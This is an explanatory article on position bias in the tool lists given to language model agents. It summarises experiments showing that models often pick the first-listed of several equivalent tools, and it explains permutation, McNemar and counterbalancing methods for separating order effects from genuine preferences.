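# Position and ordering bias in lists of tools offered to language model agents

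## How does a language model agent see its list of tools?

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks as well as write replies. The model itself only produces text, so it needs tools to check a forecast, send an email or search a database. Tools are functions that other software runs when the model calls them. The host, which is the application around the model, gives the model a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description of what the tool does, and a parameter schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts.

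When several tools could do the same job, models often call one near the top of the list, regardless of which tool it is. Researchers call this position bias or ordering bias. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on groups of interchangeable tools and found that the models either kept choosing one provider or leaned towards tools listed earlier in the prompt. These two patterns can look the same in a log of an agent's calls.

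### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "What is the weather in Lisbon?", and the host has three weather tools. The host collects their definitions, puts them in some order and sends them to the model with the question. Most developers do this through a field in the model provider's programming interface (API), usually named `tools`. Although this field takes structured data, the model receives the definitions and the conversation together as one input.

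A language model agent sees its list of tools as text in its prompt. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API "constructs a special system prompt" from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any instructions the developer wrote. The template starts with a sentence saying that tools are available, followed by formatting rules, the tool definitions and then the developer's instructions. OpenAI's models get their tools in much the same way. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes functions as "injected into the system message" in a syntax the model was trained on, which is why customers pay for tool definitions as input tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

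A developer can also skip the field and type the list directly into the system prompt. The formatting may then differ, and the provider's own format has the advantage of matching the training data. Either way, the model gets one long string, since a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them.

Providers of closed models rarely show that string in full. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, though, OpenAI (2025) published the exact format, and a list of three weather tools in that style looks like this (the tools are invented):

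```
# Tools

namespace functions {

// Returns present conditions for a named place.
type skycast_weather = (_: {
place: string,
}) => any;

// Looks up the weather right now in any town.
type metro_weather = (_: {
city: string,
units?: "metric" | "imperial",
}) => any;

// Reports temperature, wind and rain.
type openfield_weather = (_: {
location: string,
}) => any;

} // namespace functions
```

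The lines that begin with two slashes are the descriptions, and the braces hold the parameters. The text doesn't indicate that these tools are alternatives for the same job. No order is neutral either, because the text is sequential and one tool has to come first.

The user's question follows the list, and the model then writes its reply one token at a time. To use a tool, it writes a short header that addresses the message to a tool such as `functions.metro_weather`, followed by the arguments, such as `{"city": "Lisbon"}`. The model chooses a tool by writing its name. It "cannot actually call the tool itself," as Hugging Face's *Tool use* puts it, so the host finds the name in the output, runs the matching function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model can then tell the user about the weather or ask for another tool.

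Models usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same request with the same list may lead to `metro_weather` on one run and `skycast_weather` on the next. Experiments on tool choice therefore repeat their trials and report the share of runs in which the model chose each tool.

Hosts have limited control over which tool a model calls. With Anthropic's default setting, `auto`, the model decides whether to call a tool and which one. Many models also accept an instruction to call a particular tool, but Anthropic's newest ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, reject it with an error. A host using those models can still choose which tools to list, set their order, and give advice in the prompt, but the model chooses which tool to call.

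### Why one job has so many tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets a program, called a server, offer tools to any host that supports the protocol. The host gets each server's list of tools by sending a `tools/list` message, and runs a tool by sending a `tools/call` message.

With a common standard, a developer can write a weather server once and offer it to many different agents, and other developers can write their own. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined records of 367,174 MCP tools from five public registries. After they removed duplicates and incomplete entries, they had 639 tools that get the weather and 288 that send email. Of the email tools, 169 are named `send_email`, apart from differences in capitals and punctuation. Those 169 use 78 different sets of parameters, and only 14.8% of them use the most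 common set.

Tool names can collide when a host merges lists from several servers. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends unique names within a server, but two servers may each have a tool called `search`. The host then needs a way to tell them apart, such as a prefix that identifies the server.

Tools also overlap outside MCP. Blankenstein and colleagues drew their tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers sell access to web services, often for a fee per request. They easily found groups of five services that could all answer the same questions, such as what the weather will be or what language a text is in.

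### Where the order comes from

Often nobody deliberately chose the order. The simplest case is registration order, where the tools appear in the order the programmer listed them. In Hugging Face's example, a line of Python lists a temperature function before a wind-speed function, and a template turns that list into the model's input. With several MCP servers, registration order may only reflect which server the host connected to first. The MCP specification recommends that each server return its tools in a stable order, partly to save computation, but any stable order satisfies this, and the host still has to decide which server's tools come first.

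Tools can also be listed alphabetically, as they are in OSWorld-MCP, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. This puts the same tool first every time, even though it looks fair. Hosts commonly put the server's name before the tool's name, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments. Sorting these combined names orders the tools by provider first, so a company whose name starts with "A" gets a lasting advantage if being listed first makes a tool more likely to be chosen.

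Thousands of tool definitions will not fit in a prompt, so large catalogues usually rely on a retriever, as Blankenstein and colleagues describe. This is a search program that compares the user's request with the tool descriptions and returns the few closest matches. The host pastes those into the prompt, and the model picks one. If the host keeps the retriever's ranking, the closest match comes first, so position carries information about relevance. A preference for tools near the top is then not clearly a fault, and it is hard to distinguish from a preference for the tool that fits best.

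More recent systems let the model search for tools itself. The host leaves most definitions out of the prompt, gives the model a search tool, and adds full definitions only when a search finds them. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* gives two reasons for this: definitions in a typical five-server set-up can take up about 55,000 tokens before any work starts, and Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 available. Loading on demand is now the default in Anthropic's kit for building agents, according to Anthropic's *Tool search*. GitHub's *Tool search* describes the same default for Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, on models that support it.

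When tools are loaded on demand, a tool's position depends on when the agent found it. In Anthropic's version, the opening prompt holds only the search tool and any tools the developer chose to keep loaded, ideally the three to five that the agent uses most. A search returns up to five matches by default, and their definitions enter the conversation where the search took place. OpenAI's *Tool search* likewise puts newly found tools at the end of the context. A tool from the latest search is therefore closer to the current question than one found ten messages ago.

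In OpenAI's version, if a developer defers a single function, the model still gets its name and description at the start, and only the parameter schema comes later, with the search. Such a tool therefore appears in two places in the context. For functions inside a larger group, the model starts with only the group's name and description and doesn't see the functions until the search finds them.

### Position effects and tool preferences

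The effect of order depends on how alike the tools are. Identical tools have the same definition except for a label that tells them apart, such as three copies of `metro_weather` with the endings `_a`, `_b` and `_c`. A model choosing between identical tools has almost nothing but their position to base its choice on, although the label can also have some influence. Li and colleagues used random two-letter endings, such as "-xl", as the labels for their test tools.

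Equivalent tools can all do the requested job but have different names, descriptions or parameters. Whether tools are equivalent therefore depends partly on the request. The three invented weather tools are equivalent for the question about Lisbon, but they might not be if the user asked for the answer in imperial units, since only `metro_weather` has a setting for that.

Tools are also easy to misjudge from their names, since some that look interchangeable do different things. In *Day 15｜工具越多，選錯越多*, the developer davimperiald (2026) gave a customer-service agent three mock tools that seemed able to send a customer a message: `send_email`, `send_member_message` and `create_email`. In fact, `create_email` only files a copy in the customer's record. With one-line descriptions, the agent failed to email the customer in all five runs; four times it declined to send anything, and once it sent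 an in-app message instead. With descriptions that spelled out what each tool did, and with loading on demand switched on, it used `send_email` in all five runs. Five runs are weak evidence, and the test was not about order.

A position effect is the change in a tool's chance of selection caused by its place in the list alone. A tool preference is a tendency to choose a particular tool even when that tool appears equally often in every position. "Preference" here describes a pattern in the choices, without implying anything about what the model wants, and the pattern may have a good reason, such as a clearer description.

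Suppose a host always lists `skycast_weather` first, and the agent calls it for 80 requests out of 100. The agent may prefer Skycast, or it may favor whichever tool is listed first. Moving Skycast to the bottom would help show which. If Skycast still gets about 80 calls, the agent prefers it. If Skycast drops to 10 and the new first tool gets 80, position caused most of Skycast's earlier calls. Results often fall between these two, because both influences can act at once. If the host never changes the order, you can't separate them from its logs, however many requests you collect.

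An agent that keeps calling a slow, inaccurate or expensive service gives users worse results, whether the cause is the tool's position in the list or a preference for the tool itself. The host can address position bias by changing the order. Blankenstein and colleagues point out that a preference for a tool needs deeper intervention, since it persists however the list is reordered.

Providers have money at stake. Among services that convert addresses into map coordinates, Blankenstein and colleagues found that models chose some tools up to ten times as often as others that did the same job. They had rotated the list so that each tool took each place, so this gap reflects preference more than position. Under pay-per-request pricing, it would also mean a tenfold gap in income. RapidAPI handles more than 9 billion requests a month, which at its recommended minimum price of $0.00003 per request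 comes to at least $270,000 a month. Nobody knows how much of this traffic comes from agents, so the figure indicates the size of the market, not of the harm. A provider can rewrite a vague description that loses it business, but it has no such remedy if it loses business because hosts list it fourth, and it may never find out that this is the cause.

The distinction matters just as much to people who study models by observing their choices. If an agent keeps calling one company's tool, an observer might conclude that the model favours that company, or that the company writes better descriptions. Li and colleagues found an extreme case when they offered Qwen3.7-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, two tools for placing an order. They varied the server name, the tool name, the description and the parameters, one at a time. Qwen picked the first-listed tool in every trial. If they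 had kept the order fixed, Qwen would have seemed to have an absolute preference for whichever tool they listed first.

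## How often does position decide between tools that are the same?

In three sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026, most of the models tested chose the first-listed of two identical or nearly identical tools in about 80% to 100% of trials. The same model can depend heavily on order for some tasks and much less for others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose the second tool in one study but always chose the first in parts of another.

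If position had no effect, two identical tools should each get about half the calls, unless their labels also affect the choice. Real tool lists may rarely contain exact copies, but near-copies exist, such as the many MCP tools named `send_email`.

### Two copies of one tool

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, the same tool listed twice and recorded which copy each model used. The requests came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simplest test cases each pair a user's request with one tool that can handle it. The researchers copied that tool and numbered the two names, so `find_flight`, for example, would become `find_flight1` and `find_flight2`.

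A copy counted as correctly used if the model called it at least once with the right arguments and never with wrong ones. GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first correctly in 76.7% of cases and the second in 0.0%.

GPT-4.1's two figures add up to 93.8%, more than its overall correct rate of 81.0%, because a model can call both copies in one reply, and such a case counts towards both figures. If the overall rate counts each of those cases once, the overlap is 80.2 + 13.6 − 81.0 = 12.8% of cases. That leaves 67.4% in which GPT-4.1 used only the first copy correctly, and 0.8% in which it used only the second correctly.

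So when GPT-4.1 used the second copy, it almost always used the first as well. The 13.6% therefore overstates how often the model chose the second copy over the first. Calling both copies of a paid service means paying twice for one answer, and calling both copies of an email tool could send the message twice.

Qwen2.5-7B got 76.7% of cases right overall and the same share by using the first copy, so it never got a case right by using the second. But the scores leave out calls with wrong arguments and don't show which copy Qwen tried in the cases it got wrong.

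The labels weaken this test. Faghih and colleagues don't report swapping the endings, so the copy ending in 1 may always have come first. The percentages also match whole numbers of cases out of 258 (GPT-4.1's would be 207, 35 and 209), which suggests that each case ran in a single order. If so, a preference for names ending in 1 would have produced the same results as a preference for the first slot.

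Faghih and colleagues controlled for order in their main experiments, which compared a tool's original description with an edited one. They placed the edited tool before the original in one version of each case and after it in another. The final paper, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, extended these comparisons to 17 models.

### Swapping the order and balancing the names

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, addressed the label problem. (This is Haochuan Wang, not the Wenxiao Wang who worked with Faghih.) The study mainly tested whether sales language in a tool's description attracts agents, and it used pairs of identical listings as a baseline. In each trial, the model got one request and two tools, and had to call exactly one of them. Wang ran every pair in both orders and measured one tool's share of calls. That tool had one name in half of the variants and a second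 name in the other half.

Wang tested GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models, at temperature 0, which makes a model always write its most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Each task area, or domain, had 20 variants of the test. Wang ran GPT-5.4-nano on 11 domains and GPT-5.4-mini on three of them to save money.

When two tools had identical listings, both models chose the first-listed tool in about 86% of trials and the second in about 14%. The order gap was 71.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano (95% confidence interval 65.9 to 77.7) and 71.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini (61.7 to 81.7).

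The 72-point gap also means that swapping the two identical listings changed which tool the model called in at least 72% of pairs, because a pair can add to the gap only if the model's choice moves to the other tool. A preference for a particular name can't explain these changes, since each name stayed with its tool when the order changed.

The averages are nearly identical partly by coincidence, because the two models were tested on different sets of domains. On the three domains they shared, the gap was 83 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 72 points for GPT-5.4-mini.

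Wang preregistered this study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The record is a dated entry in the project's own code repository, which is weaker than an entry in an independent registry. Order wasn't one of the seven numbered hypotheses, but Wang measured it alongside the effects of praise. Preregistration still makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, and the gap is large enough that small changes to the analysis probably wouldn't remove it.

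Wang also held back three domains until the analysis was final and then ran them once, testing GPT-5.4-mini on only two of them. GPT-5.4-nano's gap remained large, at 65 points. GPT-5.4-mini's fell by about half, to 35 points, with an interval from 17.5 to 52.5, which corresponds to choosing the first tool in about 68% of trials.

Even differences that don't matter to the user can weaken the effect of position. In another set of trials, both descriptions gave the same account of what the tool does, and Wang added neutral filler to even out their length, such as a sentence saying that the entry appears in a directory. GPT-5.4-nano chose the target in 76% of trials when it came first and 29% when it came second, a gap of 47 points. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was still 78 points (86% and 8%). On the held-out domains, GPT-5.4-mini's gap was 30 points and GPT-5.4-nano's was only 5, with an interval from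 −12 to +22, so there may have been no order effect for GPT-5.4-nano.

### Wang's results for other models

Wang's earlier exploratory experiments covered a wider range of models but are weaker evidence. They were not preregistered, Wang had picked the domains because previous runs showed large effects of sales language, and several models ran at their default temperature instead of 0. The table lists the two kinds of evidence separately. A negative gap means the model favoured the second slot.

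| Model | Evidence for identical or neutral listings | Order gap (points) | First-slot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Preregistered, 11 domains | +72 | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Preregistered, held-out domains | +65 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Preregistered, 3 domains | +72 | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Preregistered, held-out domains | +35 | 68% |
| GPT-4o | Exploratory | +100 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Exploratory | +94 | 97% |
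| o4-mini | Exploratory | +73 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Exploratory | +60 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Exploratory | +60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exploratory | −59 | 21% |

GPT-5.4-mini appears three times, with gaps of 94, 72 and 35 points. The tasks and some settings changed between those runs, so a single number for the model's position bias would be misleading. The reasoning model o4-mini, which works through a problem before it answers, still chose the first of two neutral listings in 86% of trials.

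### Tools that differ only in a name

The most recent of the three studies, by Li and colleagues from October 2026, also covers the newest models. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026. They turned off extended reasoning where they could, and set it to the minimum for Gemini. None of the three studies tested Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

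In each comparison, their tools differed in one feature, such as the server name, and also had different two-letter endings, so they weren't exact copies. The researchers wrote tools for five common jobs and used GPT-5.6 to generate 50 requests for each job, which they checked by hand. They rotated the order so that each tool appeared equally often in each position. The models could answer without a tool, though they almost always called one. They could not call two at once, which rules out the double calls that complicate GPT-4.1's results.

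In one task, models placed an order using one of two tools. The tools had different server names (`order-server` and `shop-server`) in one comparison and different tool names (`place_order` and `create_order`) in another. In both comparisons, each of the five models chose the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of its 100 valid trials.

The names had almost no influence in these trials. Each model chose the more common name about 50% of the time, as expected when a model nearly always takes the first tool and each name comes first in half of the trials.

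Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with two email tools that were identical except for one tool's optional `cc` field, used to copy in another recipient. When the user's request didn't mention copying anyone in, the five models chose the first-listed tool in 81% to 100% of trials.

Adding a third tool didn't remove the effect. The researchers offered three tools that did the same thing, which was to create an issue (an entry that describes a bug or a task) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When only the tool names differed, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen chose the first tool in 79% to 96% of trials, compared with 33% for an even split. When only the server names differed, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen still mostly chose the first, while GPT and Gemini each favored a particular server name, so a difference that is trivial to one model can matter to another.

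The three studies don't show whether it matters how the host supplies the list. No published experiment seems to have compared supplying the same tools through the API's function field with typing them into the system prompt. Blankenstein and colleagues tested a different change, rewording the system prompt, and found that it changed which tools the models favoured without removing the bias.

### Why do the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 conflict?

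In Wang's exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. In Li and colleagues' order-placing trials, it chose the first tool every time, whether the tools differed in server name, tool name or description. Position also determined all of its choices between two email tools when they differed in server name or description.

The two studies agree much better on GPT-5.4-mini, the other model they share, which strongly favoured the first slot in both. The conflict over Claude is therefore less likely to come from a simple mistake, such as recording the two slots the wrong way round throughout a study.

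The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Wang | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's first-slot share | 21% | 100% |
| Temperature | 0 | The API's default |
| Tool-choice setting | `required`, so the model has to call a tool | `auto`, so the model decides whether to call one |
| Tool names | Opaque vendor names | Descriptive names with a random two-letter ending |
| Wording of descriptions | Neutral text on what the tool does, its inputs and its outputs | "Place a new order", with an explanation of the parameters added to one tool when descriptions differed |
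| Tasks | Five domains combined | Placing an order |

Temperature is a poor explanation, because changing it can't turn a strong bias towards the first tool into a strong bias towards the second. A higher temperature makes choices more random, and so closer to an even split, while a temperature of 0 strengthens any existing bias. If Claude chose the first tool in all 100 trials at the default setting, that tool was almost certainly its most probable choice in nearly all of them, and Claude would have chosen it at 0 too.

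The tool-choice setting is harder to dismiss. Under `auto`, Claude could have declined to call either tool, but it hardly ever did. Li and colleagues excluded at most 1.3% of trials for any model and task, including failed requests. Forcing a call might still affect the choice by changing the prompt. Anthropic's API builds part of the prompt from the tool settings as well as the tool definitions, so the two studies may have given Claude slightly different text around the list. Neither study tested whether that matters.

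Li and colleagues used tool names that described what the tool was for, such as `message-server-xl_send_gmail`. Wang used vendor names that gave no indication of this, so Claude had to rely on the description to know what each tool did. This difference might change how a model uses the list, but nobody has swapped the names while keeping everything else the same.

The best clue comes from other trials, in which Wang set a sales-heavy description against a neutral one. Claude chose the second-listed tool 74% of the time overall, but in two of the five domains it chose the first and second tools about equally often. The temperature, the tool-choice setting and the source of the names were the same across the domains, so the lean towards the second slot depended at least partly on what the tools were for or how Wang described them.

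That explains only part of the conflict. The lean disappeared in two domains but didn't reverse, whereas Li and colleagues found Claude choosing the first tool in several different jobs. To find the cause, someone would need to rerun Wang's neutral pairs with the settings Li and colleagues used, changing one thing at a time. Until then, a developer who wants to know which slot Claude Sonnet 4.6 favours has to test it with their own tools and settings.

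## How can a permutation test tell an order effect from a preference?

A permutation test can tell an order effect from a preference if the model gets each request at least twice, with the tools in a different order each time. If the model keeps choosing the same slot whichever tool is in it, that is an order effect, whereas if it keeps choosing the same tool wherever it is listed, that is a preference. Most experiments find some of each, and the test shows whether either pattern is stronger than chance would explain.

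"Permutation", meaning a rearrangement, refers to two things here. In the experiment, the host permutes the tool list by sending the same request with the tools in a different order, and the model chooses again. The significance test comes afterwards and shuffles the labels that record which order produced which choice, so it needs no more calls to the model. Researchers can run the experiment without this test. Wang, for instance, ran every pair of tools in both orders but measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data instead of shuffling the labels.

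### An example with two tools

Suppose a researcher has 40 requests and two equivalent tools, A and B. The model gets every request twice, once with A first (order AB) and once with B first (order BA), and calls one tool each time. These results are invented:

| Pattern | Requests | Tool called in order AB | Tool called in order BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First slot both times | 22 | A | B |
| Second slot both times | 4 | B | A |
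| Tool A both times | 10 | A | A |
| Tool B both times | 4 | B | B |

If the researcher had always listed A first, the model would have called it for 32 of the 40 requests, or 80%. A naive test against an even split would give a p-value of about 0.0002, which looks like strong evidence that the model prefers A. If A had always been second, the model would have called it for 14 of the 40 requests, or 35%, and would have seemed to prefer B.

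The order gap is 80 − 35 = 45 percentage points. The flip rate, the share of requests for which the chosen tool changes when only the order changes, is 26/40, or 65%. The flip rate is higher because it is the sum of the two kinds of flip, (22 + 4)/40, while the gap is their difference, (22 − 4)/40.

### Testing for an order effect

The null hypothesis is that, for each request, the chosen tool does not depend on the order. Since models usually pick their tokens at random, this means that the model is equally likely to choose A in either order. If that is true, the labels "AB" and "BA" on a request's two results are interchangeable, and swapping them should make no systematic difference. The test works like this:

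1. Calculate the statistic from the real data. Here it is the order gap, 45 points.
2. For each request, toss a fair coin, and swap the two order labels if it lands heads.
3. Calculate the gap again from the relabelled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, or go through every possible relabelling. The p-value is the share of relabellings with a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

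Swapping the labels changes nothing for the 14 requests where the model chose the same tool twice. It turns each of the other 26 from a first-slot request into a second-slot request, or the reverse. The test is therefore equivalent to tossing 26 coins, which can land in 67,108,864 ways. Only 35,804 of these give a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4, so the p-value is about 0.0005, and chance is a poor explanation for the model's lean towards the first slot.

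With two tools, this is the same calculation as the exact McNemar test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the test is cautious. When allowed a false alarm rate of up to 5%, it had a rate barely above 3%, even with 100 pairs. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the p-value. In this example, that lowers the p-value to 0.0003.

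### Testing for a preference

The preference test uses the same steps but records which slot the model chose instead of which tool. Its null hypothesis is that, for each request, the chosen slot does not depend on which tool is in it. Swapping the labels now changes nothing for the 26 requests where the model stayed with one slot, so the test depends on the 14 where it stayed with one tool. Those split 10 to 4 in favour of A, which gives a p-value of about 0.18, or 0.12 with the mid-p version.

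Each test leaves out requests that are ties. If the model chose the first slot twice, A and B each got one call, so the request is a tie in the test for a tool preference. If the model chose A twice, each slot got one call, so the request is a tie in the test for an order effect.

The researcher has strong evidence of an order effect and only weak evidence of a preference for A. The model may still prefer A, though. It chose A in 10 of the 14 requests that could reveal a preference, and the same proportions in an experiment with 80 requests would give a p-value of about 0.04.

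A strong position effect makes preferences harder to detect because it leaves few requests, or none, for the preference test. Li and colleagues found that position determined every choice Qwen3.7-Plus made in some comparisons, so they marked its preferences there as impossible to identify. Their conditional logit, a statistical model of choice, still produced estimates for these comparisons, some large enough to look like strong preferences.

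Averaging over the two orders can hide the same problem. In the example, A's average share is 57.5%, which looks like a mild preference even though the model's choice flipped for most requests. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, points out that even an average of 50% doesn't show indifference, because an agent that always picks the first-listed product would also produce it.

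A p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. With enough requests, a gap of two points could have a tiny p-value and still hardly matter. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the size of a change in a model's responses and its statistical significance as separate results. For tool lists, that means reporting the order gap and the flip rate alongside the p-value.

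### Flips that favour neither slot

If the 26 flips had split 13 to 13, the flip rate would still be 65%, but the order gap would be zero, so the order test would detect no effect. Order might still decide many of the choices, pushing the model towards the first tool for some requests and towards the second for others.

A test based on the order gap can only detect an overall lean towards one slot. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) explains that, on multiple-choice questions, a model whose answers never change when the options are reordered can't have a position bias, but a model without a position bias may still be sensitive to the order.

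*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) tested a Llama model on multiple-choice questions with two procedures. The flip rate was nearly the same in both, at 54.7% and 53.3%, so the model was about equally sensitive to order. But its accuracy varied much less with the position of the correct answer under the second procedure, where the measure of that variation fell from 5.56 to 0.81.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found something similar when a model compared pairs of statements in two replications of political science studies. The model's flip rates were 8.8% and 8.5%. It leaned towards the second-listed statement in one replication and had almost no lean in the other.

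### How often would the choice change anyway?

Some flips happen by chance, not because the order changed. If a model ignored the order and chose between two tools at random with equal probability, its choice would differ between the two runs for about half the requests. If it chose A with a probability of 80% in either order, it would flip on 32% of them (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Researchers therefore need a baseline for the flip rate, which they can get by sending the same request again with the tools in the same order.

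Repeated runs also allow a test that can detect order effects even when the model favours no particular slot. Suppose the model gets each request twice with the tools in order AB and twice in order BA. If order doesn't matter, the four runs are interchangeable, and the model should pick different tools as often across two runs in different orders as across two runs in the same order. The test statistic is the difference between those two rates. The researcher reshuffles the order labels among each request's four runs many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as in the real data.

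Measurements of this baseline mostly come from tasks other than tool choice, and they vary widely. In *JEV versus LLMs*, replaying 493 identical requests changed the winner in only 1.4% of cases, so noise can explain only a small part of the flip rates of more than 8%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that language models judging which of two answers is better changed 14% of their verdicts on average when run again. With that much noise, a flip rate of 15% after a change of order would be very weak evidence of an order effect.

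The noise also concentrates in close decisions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, compare 80 pairs of answers ten times in each order. With the order fixed, one judge's verdicts flipped at a rate of 6% to 8% and the other's at about 3%. The flips came from only 7.5% to 24% of the pairs, and among those pairs the flip rate was 32% to 38%. A noise baseline measured on easy requests would therefore be too low for hard ones, so it should come from the same requests as the order test.

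Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. It cut flip rates by 43% to 79% in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which still recommends three to five repeats. *ToolTweak* (2025), a study of attacks that make agents choose a particular tool, used temperature 0 and a fixed random seed for its tool-choice tests, but warns that providers' APIs can still return different outputs for the same input. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents and found that success rates on these longer tasks varied between runs with identical settings, even at temperature 0.

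### Lists with more than two tools

A list of K tools has K! possible orders (K × (K − 1) × ... × 1). Two tools have 2 orders, three have 6, five have 120 and ten have 3,628,800. Trying every order is practical only for short lists, so researchers usually choose a few.

A permutation test needs counterbalanced orders, in which every tool appears in every position equally often. Random orders do this only on average. With five random orders of five tools, a given tool has a 33% chance of never coming first. Cyclic rotation balances the positions exactly and needs only K orders for K tools. It moves the list round by one place at a time, so ABC becomes BCA and then CAB. Blankenstein and colleagues used the five rotations of each group of five tools, which took 500 calls for a group's 100 requests. Using all 120 orders would have taken 12,000.

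Researchers can balance positions within each request or across the whole experiment. Blankenstein and colleagues ran every request in all five rotations, which shows whether the model's choice changed for a particular request. Li and colleagues set the rotation according to the request and which tools had the altered feature, so that positions balanced over the full set of trials. That design works for estimating average effects but is less suited to measuring flip rates.

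The permutation test extends to longer lists with little change. Suppose a model gets one request in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and calls A, B and A. It chose the first-listed tool twice and the second-listed tool once. If order doesn't matter, every way of matching those three choices to the three orders is equally likely. The matchings give zero, one or two first-slot choices with equal probability, so this request alone is weak evidence. Over many requests, the researcher adds up the first-slot choices and compares the total with the totals from data reshuffled within each request, as before.

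With many requests there are too many relabellings to list, so the researcher draws some at random. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* that the p-value should then be (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of random relabellings and b is the number with a result at least as extreme as the real one. A common mistake is to report p = 0 when b is 0. With 9,999 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001.

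### What rotations miss

Rotations balance positions, but they keep almost all neighbours together. B comes directly after A in four of the five rotations of ABCDE, but in only one in five random orders on average. If A has a vague description that makes the next tool look better, B benefits in those four rotations. A researcher would see B do well in nearly every position and could mistake this effect for a preference for B.

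Rotations also never reverse the direction in which the tools follow each other. Imagine a model that chooses A in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, but B in the other three, ACB, CBA and BAC. Someone who tested only the first three orders would see the model choose A every time and wrongly conclude that it prefers A, when its choice depends on the order.

In *Rotation Is Not Enough*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) studied a family of such effects that they call precedence cycles, in which A gains from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. They proved that rotations do not change these effects, so neither averaging over rotations nor comparing one rotation with another can reveal the cycle.

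Yuan and Yuan also found that, on multiple-choice questions with six options, comparing the rotations captured 86% to 95% of the variation that order caused in seven open models' answers. A different set of six orders, known as a Williams square, captured 91% to 98%. They didn't test tool lists, and their preregistered test of whether precedence cycles explain why rotations do worse was inconclusive. The proof that rotations can't detect such cycles applies to any list, but nobody has measured how common the cycles are in tool choice.

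A Williams square for four tools takes no more runs than rotation:

| Run | Rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCD | ABDC |
| 2 | BCDA | BCAD |
| 3 | CDAB | CDBA |
| 4 | DABC | DACB |

Both designs put each tool in each position once. In the rotations, B directly follows A three times, but A never directly follows B. In the Williams square, each tool directly follows every other tool exactly once, and each order also appears in reverse. When the number of tools, K, is even, a Williams square needs K orders. For an odd number of tools, Yuan and Yuan suggest using each rotation and its reverse, so five tools need ten orders. That removes the precedence cycles, but each tool is still only next to the same two tools.

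Blankenstein and colleagues ran the only direct check on tools, comparing rotations with random orders for GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. They ran each method 500 times on each of ten groups of five tools, and no tool's share of calls differed by more than about ten percentage points between the two methods. They concluded that tool choice is robust to the type of shuffling.

The result suggests that neighbour effects didn't dominate GPT-3.5's choices, but a ten-point difference isn't negligible when an even split would give each tool 20%. Some of the difference is probably noise, as Blankenstein and colleagues note. Two sets of 500 independent runs can easily differ by six points when a tool's share is near 50%, and ten points was roughly the largest difference among 50 tools. The comparison also uses only average shares, so it could miss neighbour effects that help a tool on some requests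 and hurt it on others. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a current model.

### Counting requests and comparisons

Runs of the same request are not independent evidence, because they share the same wording and the same tools. In the example, the model chose the first slot in 58 of 80 runs. Treating the runs as 80 independent coin tosses gives a p-value of about 0.00007, less than a seventh of the correct value.

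Repeated runs can make this error much worse. Suppose the researcher runs each request ten times in each order at temperature 0 and gets the same choice every time. Counting the resulting 800 runs separately, with 460 calls to A, would lower the preference test's p-value from 0.18 to below 0.0001, although the researcher has learned nothing new about how the model handles other requests. To draw conclusions about requests in general, the researcher should keep each request's runs together as one unit when relabelling or resampling.

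The same applies to larger groups, such as requests about the same kind of task. In his exploratory experiments, Wang calculated how far sales language raised a tool's share of choices above an even split. The 95% confidence interval was 31 to 35 points when he counted each trial separately and 24 to 40 points when he resampled whole task areas. The wider interval better indicates what might happen in a task area he didn't test.

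Testing many models and tools can also produce false positives. Blankenstein and colleagues used seven models and ten groups of tools, enough for 70 separate tests. If order had no effect in any of them, about three or four would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

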